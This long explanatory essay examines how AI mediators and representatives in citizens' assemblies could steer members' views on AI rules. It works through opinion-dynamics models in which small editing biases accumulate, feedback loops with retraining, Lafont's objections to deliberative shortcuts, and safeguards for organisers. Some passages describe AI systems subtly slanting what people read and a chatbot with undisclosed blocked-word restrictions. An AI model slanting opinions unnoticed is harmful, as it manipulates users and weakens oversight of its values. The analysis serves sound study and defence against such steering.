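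The designs differ widely in how much information they have about each person. Jarrett and colleagues' models had a paragraph the participant had written on the exact question under discussion. A *Habermolt* representative may have an interview on the subject, or only general notes. Even complete notes would record only what a member thought before the assembly met. Deliberation often changes people's minds, so a representative would have to predict how its user would have responded to evidence she never heard.

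Suppose 60 of the assembly's 100 members would reject a rule that an AI assistant must never discuss assisted dying, and 40 would approve it. Their representatives' notes show the views of only 30 members, 18 against the rule and 12 in favour. The other 70 representatives vote the way their model leans. If the model leans towards the rule, the assembly approves it by 82 votes to 18. If the model leans against it, the assembly rejects it by 88 to 12. The verdict depends entirely on the model, so *D*, the measure of steering, is one.

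Even a poor representative may be better than leaving a busy person out of a consultation that only collects ideas, where an uninformed contribution does little harm. But in a vote, uninformed representatives can outvote informed ones. On their own, the 30 members whose views were known would have rejected the rule by 18 to 12. Adding the other 70 reversed that result and made the assembly look more than three times as large.

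## Can small AI biases add up until public and AI agree?

In theory they can. An AI that slightly slants every message can shift public opinion by several times that slant if people give one another's views enough weight. If the developer then retrains the AI on the resulting opinions, the public and the AI can end up agreeing on a position that the public would not have reached alone. So far there is little evidence of this happening outside mathematical models.

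### The invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the biases that AI models introduce when editing posts, and also modelled what happens when people repeatedly read one another's opinions through such edits. They started from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard account of social influence from 1990. Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have supported this model for small and medium-sized groups. That gives some support for applying it to an assembly, although the members of those groups did not communicate through AI.

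Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In our example, 1 could mean that an AI assistant should always refuse to discuss assisted dying, and 0 that it should discuss the subject freely. In each round, person *i* updates her opinion *x*ᵢ as follows:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is her innate opinion, the one she held before the exchange began. The weight λ is her stubbornness, meaning how much she keeps returning to that opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person *j*, and her shares add up to one. She doesn't see *j*'s actual opinion, only the version *f*(*x*ⱼ) that the AI transmits. In the simplest case, this version is:

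*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

The number *m* is the proportion of the writer's opinion that remains after the edit, and ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral. The AI leaves a text at ν unchanged and moves every other text towards ν.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and *m* is 0.9. The person's new opinion is then 10 per cent her innate opinion, 81 per cent her neighbours' real opinions and 9 per cent ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone. Unlike real neighbours, this one never changes its opinion.

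### How 0.03 becomes 0.14

Let everyone start at 0.5, and let the AI's neutral position be 0.8. With *m* at 0.9, the AI transmits an opinion of 0.5 as 0.53, a shift of 0.03 that few readers would notice. The group's opinion eventually settles at:

*x* = [0.5λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)ν] / [1 − *m*(1 − λ)]

If people are fairly stubborn (λ = 0.5), this gives 0.527, a total shift slightly smaller than the shift from a single edit. If they are less stubborn (λ = 0.1), the result is 0.642, a total shift nearly five times as large as a single edit's.

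This is because neighbours only pass opinions around, so the only fixed influences are people's innate opinions, all at 0.5, and the AI's neutral position, at 0.8. When λ is 0.1, these have weights of 10 and 9 per cent, so the group settles almost halfway between the two. When λ is 0.5, the weights are 50 and 5 per cent, and the AI has little effect.

More generally, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the final shift in the average opinion equals the average shift from a single edit multiplied by:

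(1 − λ) / [1 − *m*(1 − λ)]

The proof assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others' opinions. The multiplier exceeds one when *m*(1 − λ) > λ. If *m* is 0.9, this happens when λ is below about 0.47.

This is awkward for deliberation, because a good assembly asks its members to listen and be willing to change their minds. In this model, more open-minded members have a lower λ, so a biased AI can move them further.

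The shift builds up slowly, though. With λ at 0.1, the average reaches 0.527 after one round and 0.567 after three. If the assembly approved the rule only when the average passed 0.6, it would do so in the sixth round. The bias would have little effect on members who each read one rewritten contribution and then vote, but more on members who spend several weekends exchanging views through the same AI. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had a single round of mediation on each question, so those experiments don't show how a bias accumulates.

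### Real networks with invented opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on parts of the real Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter part had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They replaced the simple formula for *f* with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits. They let only some users adopt the AI, and ran each simulation for 100 rounds.

In one set of runs on abortion, 40 per cent of users initially leaned in favour, and without the AI the average opinion stayed against. As more users adopted the AI, the average moved in favour, the direction of Gemma's bias. Across topics, larger editing biases generally went with larger shifts in opinion. The shift was strongest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a shift is most likely to reverse a vote.

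The largest shift in the abortion simulations was 8.9 times the average bias of a single edit. In the simple version of the model, this multiplier is largest when the AI's edits are lightest, so a high multiplier can accompany a small total shift. If *m* rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the worked example, the multiplier increases from 4.7 to 8.3, but the total shift falls from 0.142 to 0.025. An organiser should care about the total shift, which a less biased AI still reduces.

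The connections between users were real, but the researchers drew the users' opinions and stubbornness at random. They also assumed that adopters use the AI for every post, that people average the opinions they read, and that nothing outside the network influences anyone. An assembly member might be persuaded by one good argument and ignore ten weak ones, or an expert might tell her that a popular claim is false. In a group with human facilitators, someone might notice that the rewritten contributions all sound oddly cautious.

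Some of the simulation results are also hard to interpret. On the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some individuals' opinions never settled, even though the average did. In a variant where people with strong opinions use the AI less, the average moved further in the direction of the AI's bias. One might expect the opposite, and the paper doesn't explain why this happened. The model is useful for showing that accumulation is possible, but not for predicting how far a particular public will move.

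### When the AI learns from the public

Tsirtsis and colleagues keep the AI fixed, but a developer may retrain it on what people say or prefer. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) combines the Friedkin–Johnsen model with an AI that is retrained in this way. In what the researchers call a "predictive loop", a model's predictions influence people, and the developer then updates the model with the results. ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), where two of the researchers work, argues that earlier research missed this loop because models of opinion usually left out the algorithm, while models of platforms left out the social network. The institute describes the loop as a primary driver of otherwise unexplained similarity in people's opinions. This is a strong claim for a new model and will need testing on other data.

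A simple extension of the worked example, not taken from either paper, illustrates how such a loop could affect a check on an AI's values. After the public's opinion settles, the developer moves the AI's neutral position halfway towards it. That opinion then becomes the public's innate opinion for the next cycle. Everything else stays the same, with λ at 0.1 and *m* at 0.9. The table compares this with a public whose innate opinion returns to 0.5 before every cycle.

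| Cycle | Public (innate opinion updated) | AI | Public (innate opinion fixed at 0.5) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.721 | 0.642 | 0.721 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.577 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.509 | 0.514 |

When the public's innate opinion is updated, both sides settle at about 0.69. The developer accepted the public's result as a correction in every cycle and could truthfully report that the AI moved towards the public. But the public moved by 0.19 and the AI by only 0.11.

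Deferring to the public completely would not solve the problem. If the developer had moved the AI all the way to the public's result after the first cycle, both would have settled at 0.642, an opinion that the AI's own earlier bias had helped to produce.

Someone who knew only that the public and the AI now agreed also couldn't tell how they came to agree. A public that started at 0.90 and an AI that started at 0.58 would also settle at about 0.69, as would a public and an AI that both started there. With λ at 0.5 and the original starting points, they would settle at 0.55, and this time the AI would have moved more than the public.

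### A source of opinion outside the loop

When the public's innate opinion stays at 0.5, the AI gradually returns to 0.5. Each cycle brings in an opinion that the AI did not influence, so the public keeps correcting the AI. The first verdict is just as biased as in the other case, but the errors shrink instead of becoming permanent.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of loop. In its model, an AI generates several outputs, users pick the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the next version on those picks. Meanwhile, users' preferences drift towards whatever the AI produces. If the developer trains only on these picks, an output with a large enough early advantage eventually takes over completely. If the developer mixes in enough data from a fixed outside source, the system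 reaches the same end state wherever it started.

However, that end point depends on the outside data. Wei and colleagues offer a method for choosing this data so that the system keeps a desired level of diversity. But whoever chooses the data can also influence the result. If the system is meant to check AI values, a developer that picks its own outside source could replace one bias with another.

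It may also be hard to find opinions that are outside the loop. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the fixed opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model may come from the media or other sources. Everyday chatbot use could be one such source, and it would also affect the members of a human-only arm.

Members of an assembly are also a poor guide to the wider public once the AI has influenced them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies predictions that change the people they describe, and finds a trade-off between changing people and learning from them. In its worst case, people in the sample conform to a prediction, which makes it look correct, while the wider population does the opposite. If an AI predicted that members would favour caution, and its summaries then made them more cautious, their verdict would confirm the prediction without showing what other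 people think.

### Evidence of real feedback

The illustration exaggerates how quickly a public and an AI would influence each other. An assembly of 100 people does not reset an entire country's opinions, and developers have so far made only small changes in response to public deliberations. But the public and AI can influence each other without an assembly, because developers train models on users' ratings and newly written text, and models may have influenced both.

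*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such loops can entrench false beliefs because people count the same evidence twice. For example, someone tells a chatbot that she leans towards caution, the developer trains the next version on her conversation and many like it, and the new version recommends caution. She takes this as an independent opinion and becomes more confident, although it was partly based on her own.

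In their mathematical model, one AI learns from *n* people who each try to estimate an unknown quantity. Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives each person's stated belief, and *h* the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group fails to find the true answer if:

*n* × *a* × *h* > 1

With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Crossing it gets easier as the number of people grows, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. The model also assumes that nobody suspects the double counting and that people never talk to one another. The question of whether an AI should discuss assisted dying may have no true answer, but people could still mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for independent support.

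Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people's views ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about humans, since groups of language models can agree far more readily than groups of people.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' own messages. If new versions of a model feed people's ideas back to them, this variety should start falling faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, it did at all three version changes they could test.

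The other results were mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. A new version might also lead people to use a chatbot for different tasks, which would change their messages without changing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that researchers without access to a company's chatbot could run a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters what the chatbot shows to some users.

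## Is AI mediation a shortcut that deliberative democracy forbids?

If an AI mediator had no leaning and reported every member's view accurately, *D*, the measure of steering, would be zero. Some democratic theorists would still object to using it, because they think people govern themselves only if they can work through the reasons for a decision and accept it as their own. On this view, a process that reaches the right decision without the people it governs is a shortcut around self-government.

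Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, develops this argument in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*. She wrote about institutions such as mini-publics, not about AI, but her argument applies twice to an AI-assisted assembly, because the public has to accept the assembly's verdict and the assembly has to accept the mediator's account of what its members think. Lafont gives good reasons not to let an assembly settle a question on everyone's behalf, and her argument also counts against some mediator designs. It is much less convincing against AI assistance in general.

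### Why being right isn't enough

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) argues that citizens can't save time by ignoring one another's opinions, as scientists can by ignoring theories that experiments refuted long ago. People who must obey a law have as much right to shape it as anyone else, so the majority owes the minority a justification that answers its actual concerns, even if they seem foolish. The minority can come to accept the law for its own reasons only if it gets such a justification.

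Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. The mother may be certain that he is wrong, but she still owes him a response to his view. If she instead forbade him to eat a vegan diet, she might find while answering him that he had the better argument. Having to justify a rule gives the weaker side a chance to overturn it, and a check on an AI's values is meant to provide the same chance.

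A value document isn't a law, and someone who dislikes one assistant's rules can often use another. So the argument is weaker against a developer that consults an assembly voluntarily than against a regulator that imposes the assembly's rules on every assistant. But a developer that defends a rule by saying "the public approved it" still speaks for millions of people who had no part in the decision.

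### What makes deference blind

Lafont objects to "blind deference", and she distinguishes three meanings of the term. A citizen might accept an assembly's verdict on whether AI assistants should discuss assisted dying. Her deference is *informationally* blind if she knows nothing about the subject. It is *reflectively* blind if she has no reason to defer to this assembly. It is *politically* blind if she has no reason to expect the assembly to decide as she would, given her own values and the relevant information.

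Lafont's book is only about political blindness. Someone who knows nothing about pensions can sensibly follow a trade union that shares her aims, and she keeps some control over the result by choosing whom to follow. But she might have excellent reasons to think a panel of economists will find the correct policy and still be politically blind, because that policy might go against everything she cares about.

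For Lafont, deference is blind only when citizens have no reason to expect to agree with the decision, so that for all they know it could go either way. Any reason, even a weak or mistaken one, is enough to avoid this. She wants to rule out only this extreme case, and doesn't demand that citizens approve every decision or make it directly.

### Following a majority of strangers

Lafont argues that a citizen who follows the majority of a mini-public cannot assume that it shares her values. An assembly that mirrors the population will include people who share her values and people who reject them. So on Lafont's view, unless the vote is unanimous, the citizen has no more reason to think that the majority shares her values than that the minority does.

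That goes too far as a claim about probability. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen members approve a rule after deliberating, a citizen who knows nothing else should put her own chance of approving it at about 60 per cent. Robert Goodin, one of the critics Lafont answers, cites a related proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. Lafont accepts that someone who defers to the majority for this reason isn't doing so blindly.

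But the citizen usually does know something else, namely what she values. Suppose 30 of the 100 members put a patient's freedom to choose above everything else, and only six of them approve a rule that assistants must refuse to discuss assisted dying. The other 54 votes for the rule come from the remaining 70 members. If she also puts freedom first, her estimate should change:

P(she would approve, given only the total) = 60/100 = 0.6

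P(she would approve, given that she puts freedom first) = 6/30 = 0.2

If she saw only the total, she would accept a rule that she would probably have rejected. With the breakdown, she can follow the members who think as she does. People seem to judge assemblies this way in practice. In a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien that Lafont discusses, people wanted an assembly to include both members who were like them on the trait relevant to the issue and members from the opposing camp.

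An AI mediator can remove this information. If the assembly publishes a single statement that assistants should answer questions about assisted dying but never raise the subject, a citizen who puts freedom first can't tell whether members like her supported it or gave up. A deliberative poll avoids this problem if the organisers publish the answers by group.

### Why the reasons have to survive

Jane Mansbridge, another of Lafont's critics, seems to hold that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise someone to decide and can withdraw that authority. Lafont replies that people could freely hand all their decisions to a dictator on the same terms, and that nobody would call the result a democracy.

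Goodin raises a harder case for Lafont. Citizens who care most about decisions being correct might endorse whatever the majority decides because they believe majorities are usually right. Lafont answers that people cannot make a decision their own without knowing the reasons for it, because those reasons determine what else they have to believe. In her example, a majority might permit editing the genes of human embryos because they think it is harmless, or because they think the benefits outweigh the risks, and each reason has different consequences for other policies.

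The same is true of assisted dying. An assembly might want an assistant to refuse because chatbots get medical facts wrong, because vulnerable people are easy to influence, or because assisted dying is immoral. A rule based on medical mistakes should lapse once the models improve, while a rule based on influence should probably also cover conversations about extreme fasting. A citizen who knows only the verdict can't tell which of these reasons the assembly had.

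A developer has the same problem, since training has to extend the rule to situations the assembly never discussed. So keeping the members' reasons with their verdict is of practical use even to someone who rejects Lafont's theory of democracy. A mediator may find wording everyone can accept by leaving out the reasons, because members who agree on a rule often disagree about why.

### What Lafont would let an assembly do

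James Fishkin objects that good mass deliberation usually isn't available. He thinks the second-best option is then a mini-public with a direct connection to government, and that one that only informs the public is mere talk. Lafont says she is happy to accept a second-best route, but that letting a few people decide while everyone else obeys leads away from self-government.

She doesn't want to abolish mini-publics. Newspapers improve public debate even though few people write for them, and a mini-public could do the same. Campaigners could use its findings to challenge a policy, voters could consult it before a referendum, and it could examine new issues before most people have an opinion. Ireland's assembly on abortion came close to this. Wichers recounts in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* that its 99 randomly selected citizens made recommendations that about 66 per cent of voters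 later approved.

Some defenders of mini-publics want much the same thing. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest that citizens follow a recommendation if it matches what they already think, but look into the arguments if they are undecided, if they disagree, or if the majority was as small as 52 per cent. Lafont doesn't object to this, but she disagrees with Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren, who would let citizens with no view on an issue vote as a mini-public recommends without examining its arguments. If enough of them did so, she argues, a proposal with 65 per cent support could win 80 per cent of the vote, and its opponents would face a false consensus.

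Lafont accepts that an assembly may have some formal power, as long as it doesn't bypass the public. She supports a proposal for citizen-initiated assemblies that send their recommendations to parliament. She also defends constitutional courts because the losing side receives written reasons, which it can use to reopen the argument. For AI values, her reasoning suggests giving an assembly the power to make a developer defend a rule in public. She would find it harder to accept an assembly that replaced the rule with its own, even if the new rule were better.

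### From the assembly to the mediator

Members who approve a mediator's text are also deferring, but with the Habermas Machine this isn't politically blind deference. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and each member then ranks the best ones herself. This gives her some reason to expect the result to fit her views, and Lafont requires no more than that.

But this test is easy to pass, and passing it doesn't show whether members know one another's reasons. The table shows a member's path through a process that uses the Habermas Machine.

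| Stage | What she can judge for herself | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Whether its arguments convince her | That it includes the main arguments |
| Learning what others think | Very little, as she never meets them | The mediator's account of their reasons |
| Drafting and selection | Nothing | That the drafts she never saw were no better |
| Ranking and critique | Whether a text fits her own view | Whether it fits anyone else's |
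| Final choice | Whether she can accept the text | That others accept it for the reasons it gives |

A member's critique and vote are real powers, and Tessler and colleagues rely on them to defend the machine, describing its statements as proposals that participants can criticise, approve or reject. However, a member can use these powers only to protect her own view. If the statement claims that the group was worried about vulnerable patients, each member can say only whether she was worried herself, so nobody can say whether the claim is true of the group.

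A human rapporteur who drafts an assembly's report raises much of the same difficulty. She also chooses what to include, discards drafts that nobody else sees, and tells each table what the others said. If this were enough to make a process undemocratic, most citizens' assemblies would be undemocratic too, since somebody has to write their reports.

Members can question a human rapporteur, though. She was in the room, so she can recall who made a point and how others responded. A language model can also explain its draft, but it writes the explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe how the draft was produced. The Habermas Machine has one advantage over a rapporteur, because organisers could keep its predicted rankings for members to inspect, while she has no such record of her own judgement. With a good record, deferring to a model may be no worse than deferring to a person,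 but without one, members can't rely on the model's explanation or check its work.

### Agreement as the goal

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Nicolás Palomo Hernández, a political theorist at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Italy, argues that the machine's design makes agreement the goal of deliberation. The process always ends with a group statement, so members can't conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. He relied on the published design because he could not study the machine in use; DeepMind has run it only in its own experiments.

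Palomo Hernández also thinks DeepMind misread Habermas. In his account, Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it. Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article, and he thinks any decision should remain open to challenge, including decisions about the procedure.

Wichers goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. In her view, democracy lets people lose an argument and try again, so designing a system to produce agreement settles in advance a question that the participants should have decided. She calls this problem categorical, meaning that a better objective for the software would not fix it.

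Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean consensus. A group statement could list the points on which members agree and disagree, which would give them an agenda for their next discussion. Members might also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without agreeing with it.

This answers Palomo Hernández in principle, but the machine DeepMind tested wasn't designed to detect disagreement, and it returned a statement whatever the members thought of it. Organisers could fix this by adding "none of these" to the ballot and including a draft that sets out the disagreement, so the objection applies to this design rather than to AI mediation as such.

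For the same reason, Wichers is wrong to call the problem categorical. The method for choosing a slate of statements doesn't require agreement, since it is designed to give each sizeable group a statement it likes. Wichers is right that somebody still has to choose the objective, but that is also true of a human-run citizens' assembly, where facilitators are usually looking for common ground too.

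Disagreement about an AI's behaviour is also harder to leave unresolved than disagreement about politics. When a dying man asks an assistant about assisted dying, it will either answer or refuse, however divided the assembly was. A statement that records the division should therefore also specify how the assistant should behave in the meantime and whether users can change that behaviour.

### Deliberating alone

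Palomo Hernández doesn't think using the Habermas Machine counts as deliberation, because participants never have to defend their views to someone who disagrees. He also objects that the machine takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people reconsider what they want.

Part of Palomo Hernández's evidence is out of date. He describes a formula that adds up predicted scores, but the 2022 system used that formula, and the 2024 version counts rankings. People's preferences weren't fixed either, since some participants changed their minds. He attributes those changes to an algorithm's prediction of what people would find acceptable, not to other participants' arguments. DeepMind's finding that reading one another's paragraphs did not raise agreement partly supports him.

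In *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines citizens in separate pods, making policy by talking only to a machine. He argues that even if this private participation produced good policies, citizens would miss the arguments and emotional reactions through which people come to understand one another's values.

Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer, but point out that people may be more candid in private, when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the experiments, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. These results are reassuring about social pressure but less informative about steering, which people often fail to notice.

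Whether an assembly needs empathy depends on its purpose. Two communities recovering from a conflict need it more than a panel reviewing a chatbot's rules. But contact between members also matters to a check on AI, because it lets them catch errors in the mediator's account of the group. Someone who spent a weekend at a table with five others can read the draft and say "that isn't what Maria meant." People in Sætra's pods have no such contact, so none of them can contradict the mediator.

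This objection is strong against private mediation, and stronger against AI representatives that deliberate in people's place. It hardly applies if members talk first and use a mediator afterwards. Tessler and colleagues suggest one such arrangement, in which a human facilitator edits the machine's draft before showing it to the group. Translation software may even improve relations, because it lets people who don't share a language argue with each other.

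### The people who can't attend

Defenders of AI mediation often reply that ordinary deliberation is undemocratic too, because it excludes people who don't have the time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill over shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Citizens' assemblies recruit more fairly, but typically have only 50 to 200 members.

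Delay is also a problem. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped to redesign the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys. Many doctors and patient groups praised the result of this public deliberation about the values in a piece of software, but it took 20 years. Developers replace AI models far more often than that, so an equally slow process would be judging systems that nobody uses any more.

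Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, favours using AI to expand deliberation, but she proposes abandoning the ideal of everyone taking part in one common deliberation. Palomo Hernández quotes her suggestion to "instead settle for an approximation", such as a very large online forum or many mini-publics in rotation. He replies that adding participants achieves little if each of them only submits an opinion and ranks some texts.

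The argument from exclusion is a good answer to anyone who thinks a human-only assembly is automatically more democratic, but it is a weaker answer to Lafont. In a country with 50 million adults, an assembly of 100 includes one adult in 500,000. With AI, organisers might manage 10,000 participants, or one in 5,000. That would be a real improvement, but the other 49.99 million adults would still have to decide whether to accept a verdict they had no part in. They need to see the reasons for it, and those are harder to report when there are more participants.

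### Help that stops short of a conclusion

Enríquez and colleagues propose that AI should support people's thinking but never supply their conclusions. It could translate, explain technical material, or ask someone to spell out the arguments for her own view. They report that a chatbot that only asked such questions made people's positions less extreme, and that its users felt as much in control as people in the other groups. This fits the later experiment on AI-guided reflection, although a model's choice of questions can still affect what people think about.

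The line between helping and concluding is less clear than they suggest. Their list of acceptable uses includes summarising thousands of contributions, which involves drawing a conclusion about which contributions matter. A better test might be whether a member who doubts the AI's output can check it against the original material. Translation passes if the original stays available and someone present can read it. A summary passes if each claim links back to the comments behind it. An AI representative that votes for an absent person fails, because there may be no original opinion to consult.

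Enríquez and colleagues also warn that people who leave their thinking to a model may get worse at thinking for themselves. The warning applies to any tool that argues or writes for people, but hardly to software that manages a speaking queue.

### Objections that reach every tool

Other criticisms apply however the tool is designed. Palomo Hernández argues that enthusiasts for deliberative technology treat political problems as technical ones, such as how to include more people at a lower cost. They leave out parties, unions and campaign groups, which connect a small forum to the wider public and keep up the pressure after it closes. He reminds developers and political theorists that they can decide not to build a tool.

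This criticism applies to every use of AI in deliberation, but almost equally to an assembly that uses none. With or without AI, members chosen by lot attend as individuals, and a developer can ignore their recommendations if no organised group takes them up, so banning the software wouldn't help. The criticism is a reason to let outside groups see an assembly's evidence and campaign on its findings, which is also how Lafont would use a mini-public.

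The question of who controls the tools is more specific to AI. DeepMind's researchers removed any discussion questions that might provoke offensive comments. They used a model to draft the questions, and Palomo Hernández also notes that the examples they gave it included one about horoscopes but none about regulating big technology companies. He concedes that the questions aren't part of the machine and that a group could use it to discuss its own topic. He also suspects that such research serves as marketing for Google by making AI seem less risky and regulation less urgent. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, but an assembly judging an AI company's values has good reason to refuse an agenda or a mediator from that company.

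Wichers describes a chatbot that Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used before the 2026 lower house election. It answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions, which helped the party notice voters who doubted the tax cuts its rivals were promising. The party took up their position and won 11 seats. Wichers admires this use of AI because the chatbot didn't try to produce agreement. The party still had to decide what to do with the suggestions, and voters could punish it for deciding badly.

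But the parts of the code that Team Mirai published included a list of blocked words that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about these restrictions. The chatbot also ran on Anthropic's Claude, which has limits of its own. If an assembly used a similar chatbot to learn about assisted dying before reviewing Claude's rules, those rules could have shaped the answers its members received.

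## Which safeguards limit steering, and what do they leave open?

Organisers can limit steering at every stage of an assembly, mainly by keeping what people wrote or said themselves and comparing it with what the AI produces. But researchers have tested very few of these safeguards in settings that resemble an assembly. Warning people about the AI is the easiest safeguard and among the best tested, but it mostly failed.

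### The advice organisers get

Official guidance is stronger on principles than on procedure. The OECD's *What can governments do?* (2026) pairs each risk of using AI in citizen participation with possible remedies. It recommends audits and public registers of automated systems for skewed data, and offline ways to take part for people without digital skills. For damage to the quality of deliberation, it advises governments to choose their tools carefully, which doesn't tell an organiser what to do in practice. The Bertelsmann Stiftung brief acknowledges that operational guidance is missing. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* found only a brief discussion of digital tools in DemocracyNext's guide to running an assembly.

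DemocracyNext has since adopted an *AI Policy* (2026) that forbids its staff and contractors to upload assembly participants' personal data to AI tools or to have AI write first drafts of substantive research. They must ask permission before recording external meetings, and a qualified translator should review any AI translation they publish. These rules are sensible, but they don't cover how an assembly reaches its conclusions. The policy also approves Claude for general research and allows AI to help plan sessions, so a team could follow every rule and still use Claude to help plan an assembly on Claude's values.

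Sammy McKinney, who works on AI and deliberation at DemocracyNext, has made the most detailed list of what AI could do in a citizens' assembly. He describes eleven uses:

| Use of AI | Main risk | Suggested precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Translating | Worse results in languages with little training data | Human translators for those languages |
| Grouping public suggestions for the agenda | Richer and better-educated people contribute more | Wider outreach |
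| Simplifying and summarising materials | Bias and invented facts | Human review |
| Suggesting questions for speakers | AI replaces members' own questions | Staff review, with members building on the suggestions |
| Answering members' questions | One-sided or false answers | Human review and lessons in using AI critically |
| Facilitating | Missing tone, emotion and inequality | Mixing human and AI facilitation |
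| Measuring the quality of discussion | None named | Feedback goes to human facilitators |
| Playing devil's advocate | Pushing members towards a view | Open-ended questions only |
| Combining results from many groups | Errors, bias and a process nobody can follow | Members comment on and correct the result |
| Writing consensus statements | Harmful content and too much influence | Staff review and critical discussion |
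| Telling the public about the results | Bias and invented facts | Human review and editing |

McKinney based this analysis on democratic theory, interviews with four experienced practitioners and a case study of a global climate assembly. The precautions are therefore informed recommendations that he did not test.

Most safeguards against steering depend on a person checking the AI's work. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* (2026) explains that this may not be enough because people often think of AI output as neutral and accept it without scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer who reads only a fluent summary has little reason to doubt it, so a useful check has to give her something besides the summary to read.

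### Briefing and first opinions

The briefing is fairly easy to protect if the AI only changes the format of material that people have prepared. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that human experts help choose the evidence and prepare the first draft, and that AI then turn the text into podcasts or videos. Deliberative polls already use committees representing competing interests, and such a committee can compare these versions with the original.

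The committee can't vet a chatbot's answers in advance, though. McKinney considers question-answering an especially risky use, and suggests teaching members about bias and invented facts. But warnings didn't protect people who wrote with a biased assistant, so a short lesson probably wouldn't help much. Organisers could instead collect the members' questions, have the committee approve one answer to each, and give everyone all the answers. Members would have to wait, perhaps until the next morning, but nobody would get private answers from a model.

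Organisers should also record each member's opinion on paper before she uses any of the assembly's AI tools. Otherwise they can't know whether her view changed. Deliberative polls and the follow-up autocomplete experiment both recorded first opinions, so this is a well-tested way of measuring change. But it can't show what caused the change or detect the earlier influence of everyday chatbot use, and stating a view may make members more reluctant to change it.

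If organisers also use AI to help members reflect, it matters whether members fill in a paper form before or after using it. In some Japanese deliberations, members use a tool called Cartographer after hearing an expert. It asks them what they think and what they don't yet understand, and their table then looks at the answers together. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, one of the tool's developers, warning that the order of the questions and the language of the summaries can shape people's thinking. If members filled in the paper form first, organisers could compare it with what they told the tool.

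### Rewriting and live discussion

When AI rewrites a contribution, other members should see the original beside the rewrite. This addresses the exaggeration that Röttger and colleagues found. Having writers approve the rewrites did not prevent it, and reranking only reduced it. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers look at the originals, or whether those who do correct their impressions. A busy member with 60 contributions to read will probably read only the clearer AI version.

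Keeping the original is also little help if nobody present can read it. In 2026, the city of Esch-sur-Alzette in Luxembourg held its first "tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly", according to *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026). Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages. Chwalisz and colleagues report that at the end of the day, each member received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. This shows that human review is practical in a small assembly. Testing whether it catches slant would require comparing the summaries before and after review with what members said.

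For live facilitation, organisers can publish the model's name, version and instructions, and keep a log of everything it writes. Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to trace Grok's slant on abortion posts to a guideline because X had published Grok's instructions. In the charity experiment, researchers could see from the transcripts how a facilitator's repetition turned a hesitant proposal into the group's decision.

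Publishing an AI's instructions doesn't reveal a leaning that comes from training, and logs of its conversations help the assembly only if someone reads them before the vote. Logs also contain private stories, such as a member's account of a parent's death, that members may not want online. Organisers may therefore have to give the full logs to an auditor and publish edited ones.

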